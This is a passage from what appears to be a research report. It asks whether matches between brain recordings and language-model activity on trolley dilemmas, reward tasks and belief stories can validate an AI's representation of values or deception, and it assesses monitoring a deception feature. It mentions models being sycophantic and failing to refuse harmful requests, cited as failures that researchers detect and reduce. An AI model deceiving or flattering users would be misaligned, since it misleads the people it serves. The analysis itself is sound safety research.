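Even with better dilemmas, subtracting one set of scans from the other may pick up any difference between the two sets of stories. The personal stories contain more vivid violence, so a language model could match the difference between the scans by detecting violence, without representing any moral principle. Researchers have also scored language models against brain scans using written stories about accidental and intended harm, and those stories need similar controls for content.

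### Do people take the dilemmas seriously?

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, criticise trolley dilemmas for lacking three kinds of realism. Experimental realism means participants are engaged and take the situation seriously. Mundane realism means the events resemble everyday life. Psychological realism means the experiment triggers the same mental processes as the situations it represents.

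To test the first, they gave 84 students one of the two trolley dilemmas and asked whether it was funny or amusing and whether it made them laugh. Of those who read the footbridge version, 63% found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33% of those who read the switch version. People tend to find things funny when nothing serious seems to be at stake, so Bauman and colleagues suspect that amused participants are partly disengaged from the moral problem. Some of the laughter could also have been nervous.

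In one study, 223 people rated the mundane realism of several scenarios on a seven-point scale. The footbridge dilemma averaged 3.5 and the switch dilemma 3.9. An older dilemma, in which a husband considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, averaged 4.8. Participants also rated scenarios about abortion and gay marriage as much more realistic than the trolley dilemmas.

Researchers can exclude participants who don't believe the story, but this may not be enough. Bauman and colleagues describe two studies by Greene and others in which 5% and 12% of participants said they could not take the description seriously. Even after the researchers excluded these people, doubts about whether the plan would work affected the remaining participants' answers. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may simply doubt that a body can stop a trolley.

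Psychological realism matters most, because a very artificial experiment can still be informative if it triggers the same mental processes as real situations. People with strong moral convictions are usually uncomfortable around those who disagree with them. Bauman and colleagues found no significant link between conviction and discomfort among the majority of participants, who thought the trolley dilemmas unrealistic, but they did find one among the minority who thought the dilemmas more realistic. These two groups may also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that most participants were not reacting as they do to moral disagreements in their own lives.

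Bauman and colleagues also answer the fruit-fly defence of simple tasks by pointing out that flies would be a poor choice for studying bones, since they have none. Similarly, whether trolley dilemmas can stand in for other moral situations depends on what the two have in common. Bauman and colleagues suggest keeping the dilemma's conflict but changing its setting, for example to a manager who must decide whom to lay off.

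### What a "utilitarian" answer leaves out

Kahane's objection would apply even if the dilemmas were perfectly realistic. He argues that people who would sacrifice one person to save five are mostly not reasoning as utilitarians, so researchers have misidentified what the dilemmas measure.

Utilitarianism makes two demands, and very few people accept either. It requires people to maximise welfare, so they should sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one. It also requires them to be impartial, giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as their own child's. Ordinary morality already includes a duty to save lives in an emergency and a rule against harming people, and most people think such rules can sometimes be overridden. Someone who flips the switch may only be weighing the duty against the rule.

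The pattern of answers fits this account. People who had rejected the rule against harm would choose the sacrifice in every dilemma, but few participants do. Many studies also ask only whether the sacrifice is acceptable, whereas a utilitarian would say it is required.

Kahane and his colleagues also tested whether people who favour sacrifice in the dilemmas show more impartial concern elsewhere. They asked about giving money to people in poor countries, about whether family and compatriots deserve priority over distant strangers, and about identifying with humanity as a whole. People who gave more "utilitarian" answers to the dilemmas showed no more impartial concern than others, and sometimes less.

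People who approve of sacrificing one person to save five tend to score higher on antisocial traits. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports that, among 208 students, approval of sacrifice had a correlation of 0.24 with a questionnaire measure of psychopathy and −0.14 with concern for other people's feelings. One explanation is that some people accept the sacrifice because they care about the five, and others because harming the one doesn't trouble them much. In some of the standard dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves the participant's own life, so a selfish person has a reason to approve.

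These correlations are weak (0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance), and they don't imply that people who would flip the switch are callous. But they do mean that the answer is poor evidence of the value behind it. An AI model that cared about everyone and one that was indifferent to harm could both choose to save the five, and the difference between them matters a great deal to developers.

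### When the harm is real

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether answers to dilemmas predict behaviour. Students rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, each came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, but no mouse received a shock in either case.

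Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did nothing. In a separate group of 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would do nothing. Under the dual-process model, we would expect the opposite, because real animals should provoke a stronger emotional reaction and therefore more refusals to act.

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found a larger gap when people chose between another person's pain and their own gain. Twenty participants each received £20, which they could spend to reduce or prevent 20 electric shocks to another person. They could keep whatever was left, and a random multiplier might increase it to as much as £200. They had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched what they believed was live video of the shocks.

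On average they kept £12.52, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said how much they would keep. Their average was £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. When the researchers asked 88 others to predict the result, 74% expected people to inflict less harm when the harm was real.

The short description may have contributed more to the gap than the imaginary stakes did. FeldmanHall and colleagues ran three more versions with imaginary money and shocks, each more detailed than the last. In the most detailed, 15 participants met the other person, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 decisions. They kept about as much as the people with real money. With only 15 participants, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, but the result suggests that a vivid hypothetical task can come close to a real one. That would help researchers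 who can't inflict real harm in a scanner.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes a companion brain study by FeldmanHall's group. Hypothetical moral decisions engaged circuits involved in imagination, while real ones activated the amygdala, which is important for emotional and social processing. If that holds for trolley dilemmas too, much of the brain activity recorded as people respond to them may come from picturing the scene.

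Gold and colleagues adapted the trolley problem to a quiz show. They first asked 1,215 people about imaginary cases. In the train case, more people thought a passenger should divert the train than thought a bystander should. In the quiz show case, with £200,000 at stake for each contestant, the pattern reversed, and more people thought an audience member should step in than thought another contestant should.

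The researchers then staged a real quiz with 202 people. Five winners were about to lose £10 each, and someone could press a button so that a sixth winner lost £10 instead. Among onlookers who took a side, 67% thought a fellow player should press it and 47% thought an audience member should, reversing the pattern again. Of those who had the button, 79% of players and 77% of audience members pressed it. Yet on average, participants rated pressing it as slightly more wrong than right.

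### Can a person's answers predict their choices?

These averages show that real and imagined choices differ, but people could still rank in the same order on both. If those most willing to sacrifice someone on paper were also the most willing in the laboratory, the dilemmas would be measuring something lasting about each person.

In the mouse experiment, approval of sacrifice in the earlier dilemmas predicted what students said they would do in the imaginary version, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no link). For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either. However, students who had approved of sacrifice in the earlier dilemmas had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

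The failure to find a link is weaker evidence than it looks. Evans (2019) notes in a commentary that the two odds ratios come from separate samples. Based on the published figures, they differ by less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference. Only about 30 students let the five mice be shocked, which leaves little variation to predict. Students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, although Bostyn and colleagues found that the students' level of doubt didn't change the results.

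A larger experiment with human victims did find a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants across two studies decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person. To redirect it, participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. The shocks were real, and the people receiving them were working with the experimenters. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices "moderately", according to the paper's summary, but Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection very modest in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

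The choices were not very stable. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. That is possible even though two-thirds made the same choice again, if one option was much more popular both times.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, looked at a much longer interval. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. Each person made 15 choices with different numbers of bonuses on the two tracks. In some choices, pulling the lever destroyed more bonuses than doing nothing, so a person who pulled it was not reducing the total loss.

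People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss in the old dilemmas were more likely to do so again, and those who had once failed to pull the lever when it would have reduced the loss were more likely to repeat that. Antisocial traits had predicted some of the hypothetical answers but, as in the mouse experiment, mostly did not predict the real choices.

The best personal predictor was a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that comes easily to mind. People's consistency over five years may therefore partly reflect how carefully they think, rather than what they care about. The stakes were also so low that most participants made the utilitarian choice whenever there were bonuses on both tracks.

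### What dilemmas are good for

The dilemmas are artificial partly by design. In a real emergency, people have to guess at the odds and worry about the law, and they may know the victims. A trolley dilemma removes all this, so a researcher can change one feature, such as pushing a person instead of flipping a switch, and see whether the answers change. Kahane accepts that far-fetched examples can help separate moral factors that usually occur together. The conflict also exists outside the laboratory. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, compares the trolley to a vaccine that will harm a few people but save many more, and to a doctor who turns away one difficult patient to have time for several others.

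Moral judgments are also worth studying for their own sake. People judge politicians, defendants and neighbours far more often than they face such dilemmas, and those judgments have consequences even if the people making them would act differently themselves. A fair test of the gap between judgment and conduct would ask people the same moral question about a real case and an imaginary one. The mouse experiment instead compared a general preference with an action. Bostyn himself defends research on hypothetical judgments in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, saying that the dilemmas clearly measure something closely related to real moral thinking.

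This defence works if the claim is about judgment. Researchers could reasonably use recordings of people evaluating cases to test whether a language model evaluates cases as people do. Those recordings can't show whether the model would act on its evaluations, and people's own behaviour in these experiments is a reason for caution about assuming it would.

Researchers can also learn more from dilemmas by varying them systematically. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues proposed a method that separates three influences on an answer: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In their model, consequences determine the answer with probability C. If they don't, a norm determines it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts.

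In a standard dilemma, the consequences favour acting and a norm forbids it, so the probability of acting is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If the harmful act would also do more harm than good, the consequences count against it too, and only the last term remains:

(1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

In two further versions, the norm instead calls for action, such as stopping someone else from doing harm. Suppose Anna has C = 0.5, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5, while Ben has C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.5. The table uses these invented numbers to give each person's probability of acting.

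| Norm | Effect of acting | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids acting | More good than harm | 60% | 60% |
| Forbids acting | More harm than good | 10% | 40% |
| Calls for acting | More good than harm | 90% | 60% |
| Calls for acting | More harm than good | 40% | 40% |

Anna and Ben respond alike in the standard trolley dilemma (first row), so a researcher who used only that version would count them as equally utilitarian. The second row shows a difference between them, because Ben often does harm even when it makes things worse.

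According to Vives and Caspar, the three measures vary with people's empathy and psychopathy, as one would hope. But the method still relies on written stories. Its norm measure, N, also covers every kind of norm, so it can't distinguish someone who cares about keeping promises from someone who cares about not killing.

### What no dilemma measures

A value should guide a person's choices across different situations, but there is little evidence that answers to trolley dilemmas predict choices in other situations. Dickinson's participants answered somewhat consistently over several years, but the tasks were nearly the same. Kahane cites evidence that people who reject the rule against harm in sacrificial dilemmas are no more likely to reject other moral rules, such as the rule against lying.

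The social setting can also change what people do, and people who answer a written dilemma alone have nobody to obey or defy. Vives and Caspar describe a televised version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a presenter told contestants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. With the presenter in the studio, 81% of contestants went on to the final shock, compared with 25% when the presenter left the stage.

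A dilemma also reveals little about a person's priorities, because it offers only two options, both chosen by the researcher. Most people care about fairness, loyalty, honesty, freedom and much else, and their values include how they rank these when they conflict. When participants in the human shock experiment explained their decisions, many gave reasons beyond the number of victims or a refusal to do harm. Some wanted to share the pain out over the two rounds. Others thought that two people could comfort each other, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Labelling their choices as utilitarian or deontological would have hidden these reasons.

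Finally, values require people to give something up, and they give up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. Most of the real experiments didn't require a sacrifice either. The students with the mice lost nothing whether or not they pressed the button, Dickinson guaranteed the decision-maker's own dollar, and the quiz players knew their winnings were safe. Only FeldmanHall and colleagues made people pay to avoid doing harm. Their participants gave up an average of £7.48 to spare someone pain, though the experimenters had given them the money a few minutes earlier.

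## What have comparisons of brains and models on these tasks found?

Researchers have compared AI models directly with brain recordings made during moral judgments and the two-step reward task. They have also compared models, more loosely, with recordings of people thinking about what others believe. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison with a deception task. The matches found usually have an explanation that doesn't involve values, goals or deception.

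### Moral judgments

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predict brain activity during moral judgment and tested whether training could improve the predictions. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for moral reasoning.

The recordings came from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues. Participants read short scenarios describing moral, immoral and neutral actions, and rated how moral or immoral each action was on a scale from 1 to 4. The violations were either intentional or accidental, and either involved harm or broke rules of "purity", moral psychologists' term for taboos such as the one against incest. Participants judged other people's actions without giving up anything themselves, so the recordings concern moral judgment more than values.

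Karpov and colleagues used BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, four models that classify text instead of writing it. The largest has 864 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The researchers trained some copies on the everyday moral questions in ETHICS, a benchmark that compares a model's moral judgments with people's. They trained others to predict the fMRI data, and others on both tasks, either together or one after the other. In all, they produced 1,082 trained models.

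They then averaged the brain scores over each model's layers and reported them for three of the four models:

| Model | Brain score before training | Brain score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.144 to 0.156, depending on the training |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.237 to 0.273, depending on the training |

The largest model gained at most 0.002, which is small compared with the standard deviation of its scores, about 0.095. Even the highest score, 0.273, corresponds to only about 7% of the variance in brain activity.

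The models did learn to answer the moral questions. After training on ETHICS alone, RoBERTa-large answered 79% of the standard test questions correctly on average, and 92% in its best run, but its brain score fell from 0.173 to 0.145. Adding the fMRI data to the training did not improve accuracy on ETHICS either. In this experiment, how well a model agreed with people's moral judgments was largely unrelated to how well it predicted their brain activity.

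Karpov and colleagues also looked at how well the models' predictions worked in different parts of the brain. They used NeuroSynth, a tool that pools thousands of fMRI studies, to find the regions most associated with morality, reasoning about other minds, language and vision. The visual regions served as a control, because moral training should not help a model predict activity there. The models scored no better in the other regions than in the visual ones.

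That result is a bigger problem for the match than the low scores. Visual cortex responds to the text itself, so its activity depends on when participants read and how much text there is. If a model predicts visual areas as well as areas associated with moral judgment, the regression may be using something as general as the timing of the sentences. A researcher who reported only the score for the moral areas could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a shared moral concept.

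Karpov and colleagues suspect that they failed to raise the scores because they had too little data, and they call for more recordings of moral reasoning. Larger models or better training methods might also have succeeded. The failure therefore doesn't show that language models represent moral situations differently from people.

### Centaur and the two-step task

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available language model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments to predict what participants would choose. The training data included over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, but no brain data.

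Binz and colleagues then tested whether this training also made the model's internal activity a better predictor of brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, where each first choice usually leads to one screen and occasionally to the other. Participants played either the magic-carpet version or an abstract one, neither of which was in Centaur's training data.

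The researchers saved the model's internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. For every participant and brain region, they fitted a separate regression on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. They ran the same analysis on the original Llama and on a conventional mathematical model of learning.

Centaur consistently predicted the recordings better than Llama did, and much better than the conventional model. The comparison with Llama is more useful because the two models have nearly the same architecture and received the same text. The conventional model represents only a few quantities, such as the estimated value of each option, but Centaur gives the regression far more numbers, so it could score higher than the conventional model without describing human learning more accurately.

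In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) report that the model predicted activity most accurately in the left motor cortex. This area controls the right hand, which participants used to press the buttons. The location fits the researchers' own suggestion that the result may come from Centaur's skill at predicting choices.

Suppose a participant is about to press the button for the left-hand carpet. The participant's motor cortex prepares the movement, and Centaur's internal activity contains a prediction that they will choose left. A regression can use that prediction to estimate the motor activity. The regression would work equally well whether the participant had planned two steps ahead, repeated a rewarded action or liked the carpet's colour.

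Centaur also outperformed Llama in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, two regions more relevant to reward. The original fMRI study had found activity related to reward prediction errors in the nucleus accumbens. Both models' input included whether each choice had been rewarded, so the outcome alone can't easily explain Centaur's advantage. Centaur may have represented more accurately what participants expected to win, but such expectations don't require a long-term goal.

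In a second test, Binz and colleagues checked whether training on psychology experiments had damaged the model's match with the brain in an unrelated setting. They used recordings of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's correlations were on average 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant in any single layer. Training on human choices therefore did little to make the model more brain-like in general.

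### What Centaur's critics found

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that people read too much into Centaur's results. They describe an "ascription fallacy", in which researchers conclude that a model and a person use the same process because they produce the same output. They find Centaur's success at predicting human choices unsurprising because it was trained to match them. They also point out that Centaur has access to the full record of a session at every choice, whereas people can hold only about three or four items in working memory.

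To show that other models could do as well, the researchers gave five general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task and asked them to choose. They measured the probability each model gave to the choices people made. The table converts the scores, which are logarithms, into average probabilities (geometric means). Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Average probability given to the human choice |
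| --- | --- |
| Centaur | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% |
| Conventional learning model | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's training | 53% |

Da Pelo and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a file that listed which options would pay on each trial, information that participants did not have. When they removed the current trial's outcomes, Llama 4 Maverick fell to 51% and GPT-5.1 to about 50%. They also estimated the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from Centaur. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary language models predict human choices as well as Centaur does.

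Da Pelo and colleagues also asked three models to predict brain activity. They showed the models an example of activity in 14 brain regions, then asked for a number for each region at every decision. The models' predictions correlated with the human recordings at an average of 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. Centaur's highest score in the same paper was about 0.37.

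These numbers measure different things, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three regions usually respond with strengths of 5, 3 and 1, but respond with 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 on one decision and 4.9, 3.3 and 0.8 on the next. A model that repeated "5, 3, 1" every time would have a correlation above 0.99 with both patterns without predicting how they differed. Centaur's score depends on predicting how activity in each region changes from one moment to the next, which is much harder.

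The experiment shows how easily a model can get a high correlation across regions when it has already seen a typical pattern, but not that Centaur's score was equally easy to get. The critics also observe that Centaur's advantage over Llama shrinks in the deeper layers, which are likely to hold more abstract representations. If training had given Centaur a more human way of thinking about the task, one might expect the advantage to persist there.

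The critics agree with Binz and colleagues that Centaur predicts choices well and that its internal activity predicts brain activity. The two sides disagree about whether this is evidence of a shared process. The match in the motor cortex favours the critics, because it shows how a model can predict brain activity by predicting behaviour.

### Neurons that distinguish true and false beliefs

A deceiver has to keep track of what another person believes, and some neurons seem to respond to whether that belief is true. Researchers recorded individual neurons in people as part of the preparation for neurosurgery (Harvard Gazette, *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time*, 2021). Jamali, Williams and Cai later looked for something similar in language models (*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, 2023).

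The human participants heard short stories and answered questions about them. In one, Ned and "you" photograph an apple on a tree. After Ned leaves, the wind blows the apple to the ground, so he falsely believes it is still on the tree. In the matching story, his belief is true. Of the 212 neurons recorded in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, near the top of the frontal lobes, 49 (23%) fired at consistently different rates for true and false beliefs.

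Jamali and colleagues gave similar stories to Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 models. They treated each number in a layer's output as an artificial neuron and tested whether its value differed between the two kinds of story. In Falcon-40b, the values differed for 6.3% of the artificial neurons in the most responsive layer and for none in the earliest layers. In the most responsive layers, the share averaged 3.9% for the larger models and 0.6% for the smaller ones.

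The researchers also trained a classifier on the combined activity of all the artificial neurons in a layer. For Falcon-40b, it correctly identified whether a story involved a true or a false belief 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers tried to rule out simple explanations. The two stories in each pair had similar word counts, and the researchers analysed the models' activity only during the question, which was identical for both. When they shuffled the words in the stories, the classifier's average accuracy across all the models fell to 55%, so the words alone couldn't explain most of the result.

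However, Jamali and colleagues compared proportions and did not try to predict the human neurons' activity from the models, so their study gives no brain score. The proportions are also hard to compare, because whether a neuron passes a statistical test depends on how noisy it is and how many trials the researchers have, and biological neurons are much noisier than a model's units. Even a model with exactly the same share of responsive units as the brain could process beliefs in a completely different way.

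The classifier could also detect information that a model did not use in its answers. It was right 67% of the time on average for the smaller models, even though those models answered questions about false beliefs no better than chance. Detecting a distinction inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the distinction affects the model's behavior.

Even a strong match between brains and models on these stories would not show that they match on deception. The wind moved the apple, and nobody wanted Ned to be wrong. A neuron that responds to false beliefs could respond the same way if someone had deceived him. Its response would reflect the false belief, which is one thing a deceiver has to represent, but not the intention to create it.

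### No comparison for deception

No published study appears to have compared an AI model's internal activity with brain recordings from a deception task, whether participants were told to lie or chose to. Claims that brain data can validate a model's representation of deception have therefore not been tested directly.

The design of the existing tasks may be one reason. An encoding model learns best from varied material, such as hours of stories. In Lee and colleagues' deception game, little changed between the 46 rounds except the amounts of money. A language model given descriptions of those rounds would produce similar internal activity each time. Most of the variation would come from the amounts and the chosen message, so an encoding model would have little else to learn from.

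Researchers would also have to decide what the AI model should do in a deception game. When people and a model receive the same story, both process a text, but a person playing a deception game is deciding whether to lie. A model given a transcript of the game would be processing a description of someone else's lie. If the model played the game itself, it might tell the truth in a round where the person lied, and it would be unclear what a match between the two should look like.

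### Sycophancy in the model, ordinary language in the scanner

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) connected failures of language models to human brain data, but the failures and the brain data came from very different situations. They borrowed the idea of a brain atlas, which divides the cortex into areas with different functions.

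The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then grouped features that responded to similar tasks, which gave 270 groups, or "parcels", in the small model Gemma2-2B. One parcel, for example, responds when two statements contradict each other. The researchers linked the parcels to broader abilities and tested these links by suppressing some of the parcels. Performance on a task fell more when they suppressed parcels linked to it than when they suppressed unrelated ones.

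Sun and colleagues used this map to study four kinds of failure: hallucination, bias, failure to refuse harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compared the model's activity during normal and faulty responses and found a different pattern of disruption for each failure. They could use these patterns to detect and reduce faulty responses.

In a separate test, the parcels predicted human brain activity better than more conventional ways of representing the model's activity did, especially in the association cortex, which combines information from different sources. But the recordings came from people who were understanding natural language, not trying to please anyone, so they include no human sycophancy to compare with the model's.

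Suppose the parcel for contradictions becomes less active when the model agrees with a user's false claim, and also predicts activity in part of the frontal cortex when people listen to speech. This would suggest that both the parcel and the brain area respond to contradictions in language. It would not show that the brain area becomes less active when an employee flatters a manager, or that sycophancy works the same way in people and models.

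The experiments on the model itself are better evidence about its failures than correlations with brain activity are. When researchers suppress a parcel and the model's output changes as they predicted, they have shown that the parcel affects the output, which a correlation can't show. Sun and colleagues also say that their comparison does not imply biological equivalence.

### Length, position and word content

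Brain scores for language have a more general weakness. Texts differ in simple ways that affect both brains and models, and a regression can rely on these differences even if the brain and the model have no deeper similarity. Three of the most common differences are sentence length, the sentence's position in the text or scanning session, and the words it contains.

A longer sentence takes longer to read and usually produces more activity in some brain areas. It also changes the internal activity of a language model. If length is the only thing linking the two, the expected brain score is

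r(model, brain) = r(model, length) × r(length, brain)

Here, r(model, length) is the correlation between the regression's predictions and sentence length, and r(length, brain) is the correlation between sentence length and the recorded activity. If these are 0.8 and 0.35, sentence length alone would produce a brain score of 0.28, slightly above the best score in the moral-judgment study.

Position matters because brain recordings drift as participants tire and the scanner warms up. The blood response is also slow, so measurements taken a few seconds apart resemble each other. If a researcher randomly assigns sentences to the training and test sets, many test sentences will have appeared close in time to training sentences. The regression can then score well by using information about roughly when a sentence appeared. Holding out a whole block of scanning for the test set greatly reduces this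 problem.

Word content is harder to remove because it is part of the meaning. A scenario about incest uses different words from one about a car accident, so a model or the brain could distinguish them by subject without evaluating the actions. One remedy is to add features that represent each word without its context, then measure how much the language model improves the prediction beyond what those features predict. Dupré la Tour and colleagues did the same with motion in their film experiment.

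Untrained models are another control. Their weights are random, so they have learned nothing about language, but their activity still changes with the number, order and repetition of words. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) cites earlier work in which untrained models showed some similarity to brain activity, though training increased it. At least part of a typical brain score therefore does not require understanding the text.

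Parra tested the match using fMRI recordings of six people who read 243 sentences. The best of 19 language models scored 0.65 after division by a noise ceiling of 0.32, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.21. The match disappeared when Parra repeated the analysis with three models that had a similar architecture and training objective but had learned from proteins instead of text.

This makes it unlikely that just any large network would match the brain equally well. But a protein model can't recognise English words, so the control doesn't show whether the language models matched the brain through grammar, meaning or vocabulary. Parra also removed the signals that mark each word's position in a sentence, and scores dropped by up to 0.4. Word order may therefore matter, but those signals can also carry information about sentence length, and a model trained with them may work badly in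 other ways without them.

The comparisons on moral judgment, reward and belief varied widely in how much they controlled for these confounds. Jamali and colleagues did the most to rule out length and word content, but they did not predict brain activity. Karpov and colleagues used a visual control that could reveal several confounds at once, because timing and the amount of text also affect visual areas. The models did no better than that control.

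Binz and colleagues held out a whole block of scanning, which guards against matches based on neighbouring measurements. Centaur and Llama received the same text, so simple properties of the text are unlikely to explain the difference between them. But button presses could still explain it, since Centaur is better than Llama at predicting which button a person will press.

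## What follows from a match if the task misses the concept?

Suppose a future study gets past the problems with sentence length, word content and button presses. Researchers scan people telling instructed lies, and a language model predicts the recordings far better than any control does. The researchers trace the prediction to one feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity, and a developer proposes to monitor that feature for signs of deception. The proposal depends on four premises:

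1. The task made participants deceive someone, as well as say something false.
2. The recorded brain pattern is specific to deception.
3. The model predicts the recordings because of that pattern.
4. The same feature is at work when an AI system deceives people in real use.

Arguments about goals and values need the same four premises, and all four have to hold. If each had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If one failed, the model might still represent deception, but the match would no longer be a good reason to think so.

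### How much a match should change our minds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model has a concept after a match:

P(concept | match) = P(match | concept) × P(concept) / P(match)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 0.30 probability that a model represents deception as people do. On a task with instructed lies, a model with the concept has a 0.9 probability of matching. A model without the concept has a 0.8 probability of matching, because it could match just by registering false statements.

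Out of 100 models, 30 have the concept, and 27 of those match. Of the 70 without it, 56 match. So 27 of the 83 matching models have the concept, which means a match raises the probability that a model has it only from 0.30 to about 0.33.

Now suppose a better task gives a match with probability 0.7 if the model has the concept and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then 21 models with the concept and 7 without it match, so the probability that a matching model has the concept rises to 0.75. More models with the concept fail this task, but a match is much stronger evidence because so few models without the concept pass.

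The strength of the evidence from a match depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.125 for the first task and 7 for the second. Even ten independent matches on the first task would raise the probability only to 0.58, less than one match on the second task would. Real repetitions would raise it even less, because a model that matched once by registering false statements would probably do so again.

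### Did the participants deceive anyone?

Instructed lies do badly on this premise, as do bandit tasks for long-term goals and trolley dilemmas for values.

One reply is that a task can look artificial and still elicit what it is meant to study. In *External validity is more than skin deep*, Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) argued that whether laboratory results generalise depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on surface realism. They were defending experiments on aggression, but the argument also applies to deception. A player who lies about a card and believes the opponent might discover the lie may be deceiving in the full sense, however odd the game looks.

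The reply best supports tasks in which participants choose whether to lie. Participants who are told when to lie, by contrast, presumably understand the task as following an instruction, so by Berkowitz and Donnerstein's standard the results should generalise to other cases of following instructions.

### Is the brain pattern specific to deception?

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from brain activity. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, measured the strength of the evidence in a well-known example, inferring language processing from activity in part of Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe associated with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, that part was active in 19.1% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of the others (199 of 2,353).

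The ratio is about 2.3, and by a common convention a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, seeing activity there raises the probability that it does to 0.69. The ratio rose to 4.5 when Poldrack searched a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, so claims about large regions are especially weak.

The regions that recur in studies of lying also respond to memory, attention and effort, so there is little reason to think their activity indicates lying in particular. Researchers have already misinterpreted activity in one of them, the anterior cingulate cortex. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how early studies linked it to conflict between competing responses, and many later papers took its activity as a sign of conflict. Effort turned out to activate the region even without conflict.

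Research on moral dilemmas has the same difficulty. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the dual-process model, objects that the brain regions involved contribute to many processes. Activity in them is therefore a poor test of whether emotion and reasoning compete.

Rejecting every reverse inference would be too pessimistic, as *When fixing problems kills personal development* also argues. Poldrack and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* both point out that the starting probability depends on the task, so a well-chosen task can make the conclusion quite secure. Suppose a game leaves a 90% chance that a player is deceiving someone. A signal that is 2.3 times as likely when the player is deceiving as when they are not raises that to 95%. In a task with instructed lies, where the chance might be 5%, the same signal raises it only to 11%. The high probability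 in the first case comes almost entirely from the design of the game, because the scan adds only five percentage points.

Poldrack also suggests that networks of regions may be more selective than single regions. That is reasonable, but it needs testing each time, because the lie predictor described earlier used voxels in many regions and still responded to selfish requests that contained no lie.

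### Does the model match because of that pattern?

Even if a recording contains a clean signal of deception, the model may predict other parts of the recording. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) measured how much of a language model's internal activity a brain score depends on. They used three sets of brain recordings from people who heard stories, a podcast or a film. They limited how many directions in the model's activity their regression could use, then raised the limit until the score stopped improving. Each direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer.

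The full score required only 1 to 3% of the available directions, or 40 to 120 for a layer of 4,000 numbers. A method that picked the directions in which the model's activity varied most needed hundreds to reach the same score, so the required directions were mostly different ones. If a model represents deception somewhere in the remaining directions, researchers could delete that representation without changing the brain score.

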